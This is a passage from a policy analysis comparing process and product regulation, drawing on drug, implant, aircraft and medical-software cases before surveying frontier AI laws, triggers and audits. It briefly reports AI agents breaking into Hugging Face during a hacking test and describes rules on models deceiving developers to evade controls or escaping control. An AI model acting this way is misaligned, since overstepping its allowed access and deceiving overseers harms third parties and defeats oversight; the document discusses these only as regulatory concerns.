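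Regulators have only partly shifted toward testing the product because tests still miss some problems. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug sold outside the United States, replaced one of the drug's stabilising ingredients. Over the next few years, more than 170 patients taking it developed a rare condition in which the body stops making red blood cells. The FDA still inspects factories and reviews the manufacturing process before it approves a biological medicine.

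This history suggests that the case for process regulation can weaken as instruments improve. If researchers learn to read an AI model's inner workings well enough to predict its behavior, regulators will have less reason to rely on how the developer built it.

### Breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used its certified quality system to sell fraudulent breast implants. Under European rules at the time, medical device manufacturers chose and paid a private certifier, known as a notified body, to assess their quality systems. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland in 1997. For most of the following decade, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents.

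TÜV visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and March 2008. It announced the visits in advance, and staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV never had an implant tested, and it never examined PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. A British expert review later estimated that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands.

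Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also accepted that certification was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a certifier. Schmitt then lost in Germany, but in 2021 a French appeal court held that TÜV had been negligent toward other women.

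The duty to investigate on suspicion was weak because a certifier that does not look is unlikely to find anything suspicious. The type of silicone was not what Jahn and colleagues call a Potemkin attribute, since a laboratory could have identified it in a finished implant. The rules relied on inspecting the process even though a product test was available. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices closed much of this gap. It requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

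### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. It cannot hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner itself, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed the employees who do this work. When certification of the 737 MAX began, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

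The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Late in the design process, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

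Under delegation, some Boeing employees represented the FAA while Boeing paid them. A congressional investigation cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced or perceived undue pressure. The FAA also made some decisions about MCAS and pilot training itself, with incomplete information, so delegation was not the only cause. An official who relies on a company's description of its design can be misled even if the company has no power to approve it.

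Failures in Boeing's factories came to light in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers had removed the panel so a contractor could repair rivets, but they had not recorded the removal, which Boeing's procedures required, so nobody knew to inspect the panel after it was reinstalled. The FAA then audited Boeing's production of the MAX, and Boeing failed 33 of the 89 checks, according to the New York Times.

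The missing bolts were a very different failure from MCAS. Everyone knew how to secure the panel and document the work, and Boeing had written procedures for both, but workers had not followed them. The head of the FAA told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been too "hands-off" and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The agency put more inspectors in the factories and limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

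Despite these failures, flying became very safe under a system that relies heavily on controlled processes. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Delegation does not fully explain this record, since airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also contributed. Aviation authorities also investigate every serious accident, publish the causes and change the rules, so a bad procedure is less likely to last for decades.

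### Medical software

The FDA normally reviews a medical device before its manufacturer may sell it. This works better for a pacemaker than for an app, whose developer may want to update it every few weeks. In 2017 the agency therefore began a pilot, Pre-Cert, to explore whether it could approve the developer instead. It chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the start-up Pear Therapeutics.

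The FDA planned to appraise each company on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A company that did well could release low-risk software without a review and get a shorter review for riskier products. The company would then share data on how the software performed in use. This would have been entity-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what kind of firm made a product.

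The pilot ended in 2022 without putting this system into practice. The FDA had no legal power to replace its normal reviews with an appraisal of the company, as several senators had pointed out in 2018. It could only try parts of the system with volunteers, under its existing procedures for new devices, so it had very few products to learn from. The FDA concluded in its final report that the approach would require a new law.

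The pilot therefore did not show whether a well-run company reliably makes safe software. The FDA had planned to put the same products through both the new system and an ordinary review and compare the results. With so few products, even perfect agreement would have been weak evidence. If one in 20 products from an excellent company were unsafe, ten products in a row would still all be safe about 60% of the time.

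At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A manufacturer can now ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new review, as long as it follows the plan. This keeps some of Pre-Cert's flexibility, but the FDA examines the device before it is changed.

### Comparing the cases

| | Was good process known to produce good output? | Did product checks remain? | Did failures become visible? |
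|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Partly | Yes, but with less force after 2001 | Contamination did; most illness could not be traced to a plant |
| Toxic chemicals | Each plant had to find out | Plants reported their releases | Partly, through those reports |
| Biological medicines | Only for established methods | Yes, and they improved | Often, when patients fell ill soon after treatment |
| Breast implants | Yes | The certifier tested none | After most of a decade |
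| Aircraft | Mostly, but not for MCAS | Yes, but Boeing's staff did many of them | Yes, after accidents |
| Medical software | Unknown | Yes | Too few products to tell |

Six cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. PIP and Boeing are also famous because they failed, while many certified manufacturers never cheated or had a disaster, so the comparison is better evidence of how process regulation fails than of how often it fails.

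Producers did not always follow the right process, even when they knew it. PIP knew which silicone to use, and Boeing's workers had a procedure for recording the removal of a panel, but neither did what was required. In both cases an inspector needed to compare the documents with the work on the factory floor. MCAS was harder to check, because the FAA first had to discover that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong. The FDA would have faced a more basic problem with software, because it had not established that the qualities it was appraising led to safer products.

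The two programmes with measured improvements, for meat and toxic chemicals, both kept some record of the output. The link between records and improvement may be partly an illusion, because nobody can measure an improvement without such a record. But product checks were useful even where they were too slow or too narrow to replace supervision of the process. The USDA used its record to choose which plants to investigate, and a single laboratory test of an implant could have exposed PIP years earlier.

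Regulators corrected their rules faster when failures were easy to see. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and Congress tightened the law on delegation the following year. *Salmonella* infections usually cannot be traced to a particular plant, and *Preliminary Incidence and Trends of Infections Caused by Pathogens* still reported a lack of progress against them in 2022, 25 years after the planning rule took effect.

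## Which process duties do frontier AI developers face?

By December 2026, frontier AI developers had to follow process rules in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois had passed laws due to take effect on January 1, 2027. All of these rules rely heavily on safety frameworks, in which a developer writes down how it assesses severe risks, what safeguards it applies and when it holds a model back. The rules differ in which developers they cover and how much they let those developers decide.

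Such a law needs a trigger, which determines the firms it covers, and a target, which is what those firms must do. People often confuse the two. European law requires drivers of heavy lorries to rest for 45 minutes after four and a half hours at the wheel. The lorry's weight is the trigger and the driver's rest is the target. An AI law can likewise cover a firm because of the computing power it used to train a model, what someone uses the model for, or how much the firm spends. With any of these triggers, the law can require a plan, a practice such as guarding the model against theft, or a result.

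California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, based its coverage on a property of the model, but its duties mostly concerned the developer's conduct. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly and fully, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and the attorney general could have sued if harm followed from a failure to do so. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the coverage threshold, arguing that small, specialised models could be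 just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

### The argument for covering firms

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also criticise SB 1047's trigger, but they would replace it with one based on a property of the firm. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot explored this approach, called entity-based regulation, for medical software.

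They argue first that a compute threshold quickly goes out of date. Supporters of SB 1047 chose 10^26 operations as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, but no research had shown that models above that number were particularly dangerous. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved largely by reasoning at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly below the threshold. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers models that are well behind the frontier.

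Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers train models partly on text that other models wrote, and legislators have to decide whether the computing used to produce that text counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, which repeats some of the computing. A future model might keep learning after its release, or a model above the threshold might design a more efficient one that falls below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that legislators could answer all of these questions, but that states might disagree on the answers, and that developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose the counting method that suited them.

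Some of this criticism has held up better than the rest. California's later law, SB 53, settles one question by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), noted that only the largest training runs reached 10^26 operations. The threshold had therefore not yet covered many ordinary developers. The opposite problem, that a model trained with less compute could match one trained with more, is harder to answer, and ARI also calls compute an imperfect proxy.

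A law could instead apply only once a model showed a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for one. Coglianese and Lazer found the same problem with penalties that discourage planning. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the most worrying capabilities, such as deceiving the developer. Regulators need a law partly to learn about these capabilities, so it makes little sense for the law to apply only after they have learned about them.

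Rules that only set conditions for each model would miss some risks. A model may become dangerous during training, before anyone can buy it. Other risks do not come from a model's properties at all. A spy could steal the design for a powerful new training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's internal safety systems. A developer could also use a model that is good at acting on its own together with a weaker one that knows how to make biological weapons, creating a danger that neither posed alone.

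Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier AI firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These firms change more slowly than their models, and an official without technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training run. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let the government concentrate its few experts on the firms that matter most.

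These premises support two separate conclusions. The problems with compute and the small number of firms support using a firm's spending as the trigger. The risks inside the firm support regulating its whole operation, which a law can do with any trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and call a model-based trigger with firm-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. The argument about internal risks is stronger, because a bad trigger can be fixed by changing a number or adding a condition, but a law about finished models cannot cover a theft that happens before a model is finished.

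### What different triggers would catch

The table applies four triggers to invented developers that all offer their models in Europe and spend most of their research budgets on training.

| Invented developer | SB 53, full duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | ARI | EU, presumed systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion revenue, $5 billion research budget, largest model 5 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
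| No revenue, $2 billion research budget, largest model 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion research budget, many models, none above 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| $50 million revenue, $80 million research budget, one efficient model at 5 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This leaves a realistic gap, because investors have given new AI companies billions of dollars before they had much to sell. Such a company would have to publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework and could not be fined under the law. The gap is smaller for a laboratory that belongs to a big technology company, because the law counts the whole group's revenue.

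New York's legislators originally chose a trigger without this gap. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The final version adopted California's approach instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

None of the four triggers covers a small developer with an efficient model, even if that model is as dangerous as the previous year's frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this perhaps the more serious objection to their proposal and say they have no very good answer to it. They expect that society would then have to protect its hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attackers who use AI. They are less worried that a big developer might split itself into several companies to stay below $1 billion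 each. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and with so few developers, such a split would be easy to spot.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are more accepting of thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of his veto. They call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend designing each one around the rule's purpose and being ready to change both what it measures and the number. SB 53 only partly follows this advice. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

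### Regulating uses instead

A bank that uses an AI model to reject loan applicants can harm people in ways it could not by using the same model to write birthday cards. This is the basic case for basing the trigger on use. A use trigger also suits credence goods, because the regulators of banking, medicine or law already employ people who know what a good loan decision, diagnosis or contract looks like. Those regulators can test a sample of the output and set a product standard. A rule on uses would also cover the small developer in the table's last row once someone put its model to a regulated use.

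Ball and Ramakrishnan's main counterexample is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the website's algorithm determines who sees it. Some users would have had to answer technical questions about a model that are difficult even for researchers.

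Colorado passed a law of this type in 2024. In May 2026 it replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to consumers, after Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements.

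These examples show that legislators can draft rules on uses badly, and a narrower definition of "decision" would have solved much of the problem in Texas. A more basic limitation of such rules is that a business customer cannot detect or remove a model's tendency to deceive people, because the tendency comes from training. Rules on uses therefore suit errors in particular kinds of output, but legislators need to regulate developers directly to address risks that arise there.

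The frontier laws do not cover most ordinary errors. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives a million people bad pension advice would not normally qualify. AI output is often a credence good, but these laws mainly address harm to third parties and do little for customers who cannot judge an answer.

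### Approving each model

Governments could also treat AI models like new medicines. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. Approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays off the market if nobody knows whether it is safe. A rule that only requires a plan would let the developer sell it.

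Ball and Ramakrishnan think medicines are a poor comparison for AI. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. A pill also rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas an AI service can become unsafe overnight if the developer changes it or someone finds a way around its safeguards. They think banks are a better comparison because a bank's safety depends on how it operates every day.

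Regulators of medicines supervise the producer as well as approving the product, because a manufacturing change can make an approved medicine dangerous, as with Eprex. This makes the contrast less sharp. A more serious difficulty is deciding what to approve, since developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new tools. An agency that reviewed every small change would be overwhelmed, but if it reviewed only "new models", developers would have a reason to describe a major change as an update.

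An approval agency would also have to rely on tests that are much better at revealing a dangerous capability than at ruling one out. Approval before sale would come too late if thieves had already stolen the model, or if the developer had already caused harm by using it internally. The agency could require approval before training or internal use, but it would then have much less to examine than the FDA has when a company applies to sell a drug.

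### Setting standards for the plans

ARI's blueprint would have each covered developer write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks rather than let developers decide what is good enough. A developer would be covered if it has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

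The framework would have to address five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each area, the developer would state how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, what result would make it act, and when it would notify the government. The framework would also have to include conditions for stopping development or release. Government examiners would check both that the developer follows the framework and that the framework meets the standard.

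The regulator would revise the standards periodically, drawing on developers' practices, government analysis and independent research. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next revision. The regulator could never lower the level of public protection, but ARI would let it relax a technical requirement that better science had made unnecessary.

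A named senior official could also respond to a danger that the standards had not anticipated by ordering a developer to stop training, using or selling a model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

This is the most convincing alternative to leaving the standard to developers, because it directly addresses the weakness of management-based regulation, which is that a firm can comply by writing an undemanding plan. It also needs the most evidence that it would work, since even the USDA's inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge a meat plant's plan, and meat science is much older than AI safety. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers for its examiners. These would help, but the examiners would still have to judge things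 that nobody yet knows how to measure. The ban on lowering protection has the same problem. If the regulator cannot tell how much protection a precaution provides, it cannot show that dropping the precaution is safe, so a useless requirement could stay in force for years.

Raising the standard whenever a developer exceeds it could also change what developers reveal. A company that invented an expensive safeguard might keep quiet about it to avoid having to use it on every future model. Another company might publicise a safeguard that its rivals could not afford.

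Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is compatible with ARI's, since they take no position on how strict the duties should be. They list options from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face, and say they might disagree with each other about which to choose.

### The rules in late 2026

The table sorts the largest developers' duties by the stages in Coglianese and Lazer's classification: planning, acting and output. It leaves out audits.

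| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of a model trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | As in California | Closely follows California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Planning** | Publish a safety framework; review it yearly | Same framework as California | Publish a framework; update it yearly | Assess systemic risks; under the Code, write a framework and a report on each model |
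| **Acting** | Follow the framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Follow the framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Follow the framework; report incidents; protect whistleblowers; register and pay fees | Test models, reduce risks and secure the model; under the Code, report incidents within 2 to 15 days |
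| **Output** | No limit on what a model may do | No limit | No limit | No fixed limit, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Dates** | In force since January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026; models sold before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

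SB 53 was the first of the American laws. The framework it requires must cover ten topics, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They include the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The topics also include several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's internal risks. A developer must explain how it manages the danger from models that only its own staff use, and send the state a summary of its assessments of that danger, normally every three months. The framework mostly leaves out their example of a stolen training method, because the security topic covers only the model's weights.

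The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It is one of the few duties that depend on what a model does, though it only requires the developer to report the behaviour by the deadline.

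New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The original bill had also forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which came close to regulating the product rather than the process. The final version, signed in March 2026, has no such ban. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828*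 (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. It is best known for requiring a yearly audit by an outside firm. The framework duty starts a year after the rest of the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but the delay matters little to developers that already publish a framework for California.

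The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, translates these broad duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

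The Act also bases some duties on how an AI system is used. A system counts as high-risk if someone uses it for certain purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, whatever the size of the model behind it. The same company can therefore be subject to both the rules on models and the rules on uses.

### Who writes the standard?

California's SB 53 leaves the developer the most freedom. The framework must cover certain topics, but the developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. No official approves the framework or can reject it for being too weak. The developer then has to follow it, whereas a factory under the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals does not have to follow its plan. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the *Salmonella* limits that applied alongside meat plants' own plans.

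A rule that punishes a firm for breaking its own promises can discourage clear promises. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to six weeks of testing before every release, and another commits to "appropriate testing". If both release a model after two weeks, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. A careful lawyer would advise the first developer to make that commitment vaguer, and SB 53 would allow the change if the developer published it with a justification within 30 days.

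Publication is the main check on this. Journalists, customers, employees and rival developers can compare frameworks and ask why one became vaguer. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These checks would work better against a developer that openly weakened its framework than against one whose framework had been vague from the start.

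The American fines alone give large developers little reason to comply. In the earlier constructed example, real care cost a firm $10 million. Even if every violation were caught, fines of $1 million each would make that care worthwhile only if the state could count more than ten violations. Large developers may still obey the American laws, because a lawsuit from a state attorney general would embarrass them and could reveal internal documents. The European maximum, by contrast, would be €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in revenue.

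New York could become stricter than California without passing another law. Its financial regulator has a new office with broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act. The office could specify what a framework must contain, though it is uncertain how far its rules can go beyond the statute.

The EU gives developers the least freedom, at least on paper. A company that signs the Code still sets its own risk levels and decides what risk is acceptable, but it must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must justify its choices to the Commission's AI Office, and if a model's risks are unacceptable by its own criteria, it may not proceed as planned. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risk also applies regardless of the company's framework, so the Commission could find a developer in breach even if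 it had followed that framework. The system resembles ARI's blueprint, except that the Commission judges each framework against a general duty instead of a regularly updated minimum.

### Could federal law replace the state rules?

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal statute on frontier developers and none that overrode the state laws. Congress had come closest to overriding them in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

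President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override some conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. The White House has had more success by lobbying. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican's Utah bill, much like SB 53, that passed a state House committee without opposition. It died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed".

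The administration may also control some releases directly. According to ARI, it was regularly blocking the release of frontier models in the summer of 2026 on criteria it had not specified. That would amount to approving models individually without a published standard, so developers would lack both the predictability of the FDA's system and the freedom of California's.

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting,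 the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would set only a minimum and let states keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published the full text.

The revised bill has better prospects in the next Congress because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), though Trump could still veto it. Technology companies also reasonably complain about differing state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a debate in Washington on December 1 that the burden falls most heavily on small businesses. This is true of many AI laws but hardly of SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.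 Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, opposed even a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Under a federal minimum, somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is particularly hard for process rules. ARI's blueprint contains a similar test, under which obeying the federal rule satisfies a state rule only if the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. Product rules are usually easy to compare. If the federal government allowed *Salmonella* in 7.5% of beef samples and a state allowed it in 5%, the state's rule would be stricter. But a court could not easily say whether a published framework and a yearly audit protect people better than a confidential framework that a federal examiner has approved, because it would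 need to know how much each reduces the chance of a disaster.

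## Who checks that AI developers follow their processes?

A published safety framework restrains a developer only if somebody finds out when the developer ignores it. If a developer promises six weeks of testing before each release, outsiders can see the release date but not when the tests began, so somebody has to check inside the company. Current laws and proposals give this job to the developer itself, an auditor it hires, a state-licensed private regulator, an outside evaluator working inside the company, or a government inspector.

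### Self-reports

California's SB 53 relies mainly on what developers say about themselves. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, defend this as a first step. They argue that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait, and that the disclosures SB 53 requires can provide evidence for later laws. They still think California needs a stronger system of outside assessment.

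An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right, because an attorney general needs a reason to open an investigation, and a skipped test provides none unless an employee reports it.

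A developer also cannot report what it has not noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

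### Auditors that the developer hires

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, examines a modest kind of audit in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. But the reviews also cost money, create another way for secrets to leak and can damage the company's reputation.

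The company would have to decide who does the review and when, what the reviewer may see, how to assess compliance, what to publish and how the findings affect a release. For each decision, Homewood and colleagues describe options from minimalist to comprehensive. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a developer "passed an independent review" unless the developer also explains which options it chose.

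Even a comprehensive compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework itself is adequate. It could establish that six weeks of testing took place, but not that six weeks was enough. An ISO 9001 certificate has the same limitation.

The auditor also depends on the developer for its next assignment. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard from evaluators that they must be careful if they want developers to let them back in. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a developer faces this pressure, because the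 evaluator has nothing to evaluate if the developer withdraws access.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then face less pressure over fees from the developers they evaluate, but would still depend on them for access. More than 200 researchers and evaluators went further in a letter they signed in September 2026, calling for developers to admit several groups of evaluators, each with full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff. One group could then repeat another's work, which is hard when only one has seen the records.

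### What an auditor would need to see

The table gives some promises that a framework might contain, with the evidence needed to check them.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of tests before release | The release date | Dated logs showing which version staff tested |
| No release if tests find a dangerous capability | A summary of the results | Every run, including discarded ones, and the means to repeat some of them |
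| Protection of the model's weights from theft | A description of the safeguards | Access records, and permission to attempt a break-in |
| Senior staff weigh the risks before release | The decision | Minutes, internal messages and interviews with anyone who disagreed |

Current assessments rarely go this far. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI auditing. They observed that even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. They also argued that an audit should cover the whole organisation instead of a single model, a similar argument to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan made about regulation.

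One proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence their findings deserve. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems within a limited time, and AAL-4 is continuous verification meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Under the proposal, AAL-1 would be the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels need methods that do not exist yet.

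Auditors with continuous access are more likely to catch a skipped test. Suppose a developer makes 20 important changes to its models in a year and skips a required test for one of them. An auditor who examines five changes at random has a 75% chance of missing the skipped test. If the developer picks the five, the chance is close to 100%. An auditor with access to the records all year could check all 20.

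Publishing the audit's level would help readers interpret a clean report, because finding no problems means more when the auditor was able to detect them. But the level describes only the audit, so readers would also need the findings. A company with very weak safeguards could still undergo a very thorough audit.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested a larger role for private firms in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Their system would work roughly as follows:

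1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods it expects to achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy regulation from one of them, but may choose which.
4. The government monitors the private regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fall short.

Unlike an ordinary auditor, a private regulator would write the detailed rules. It could pay engineers more than a public agency can, and it would profit from finding cheaper ways to prevent accidents. Companies would choose regulators that achieved the government's goals at the lowest cost.

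Developers might also choose the most lenient private regulators, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The government's monitoring in step 4 is meant to prevent this. It could work well for car accidents, which are frequent and easy to count, but it would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator keeps each developer's chance of causing a disaster at 0.1% a year, while a lax one allows 1%. If each supervises five developers for ten years, the chance of no disasters is 95% under the careful regulator and still about 60% under the lax one.

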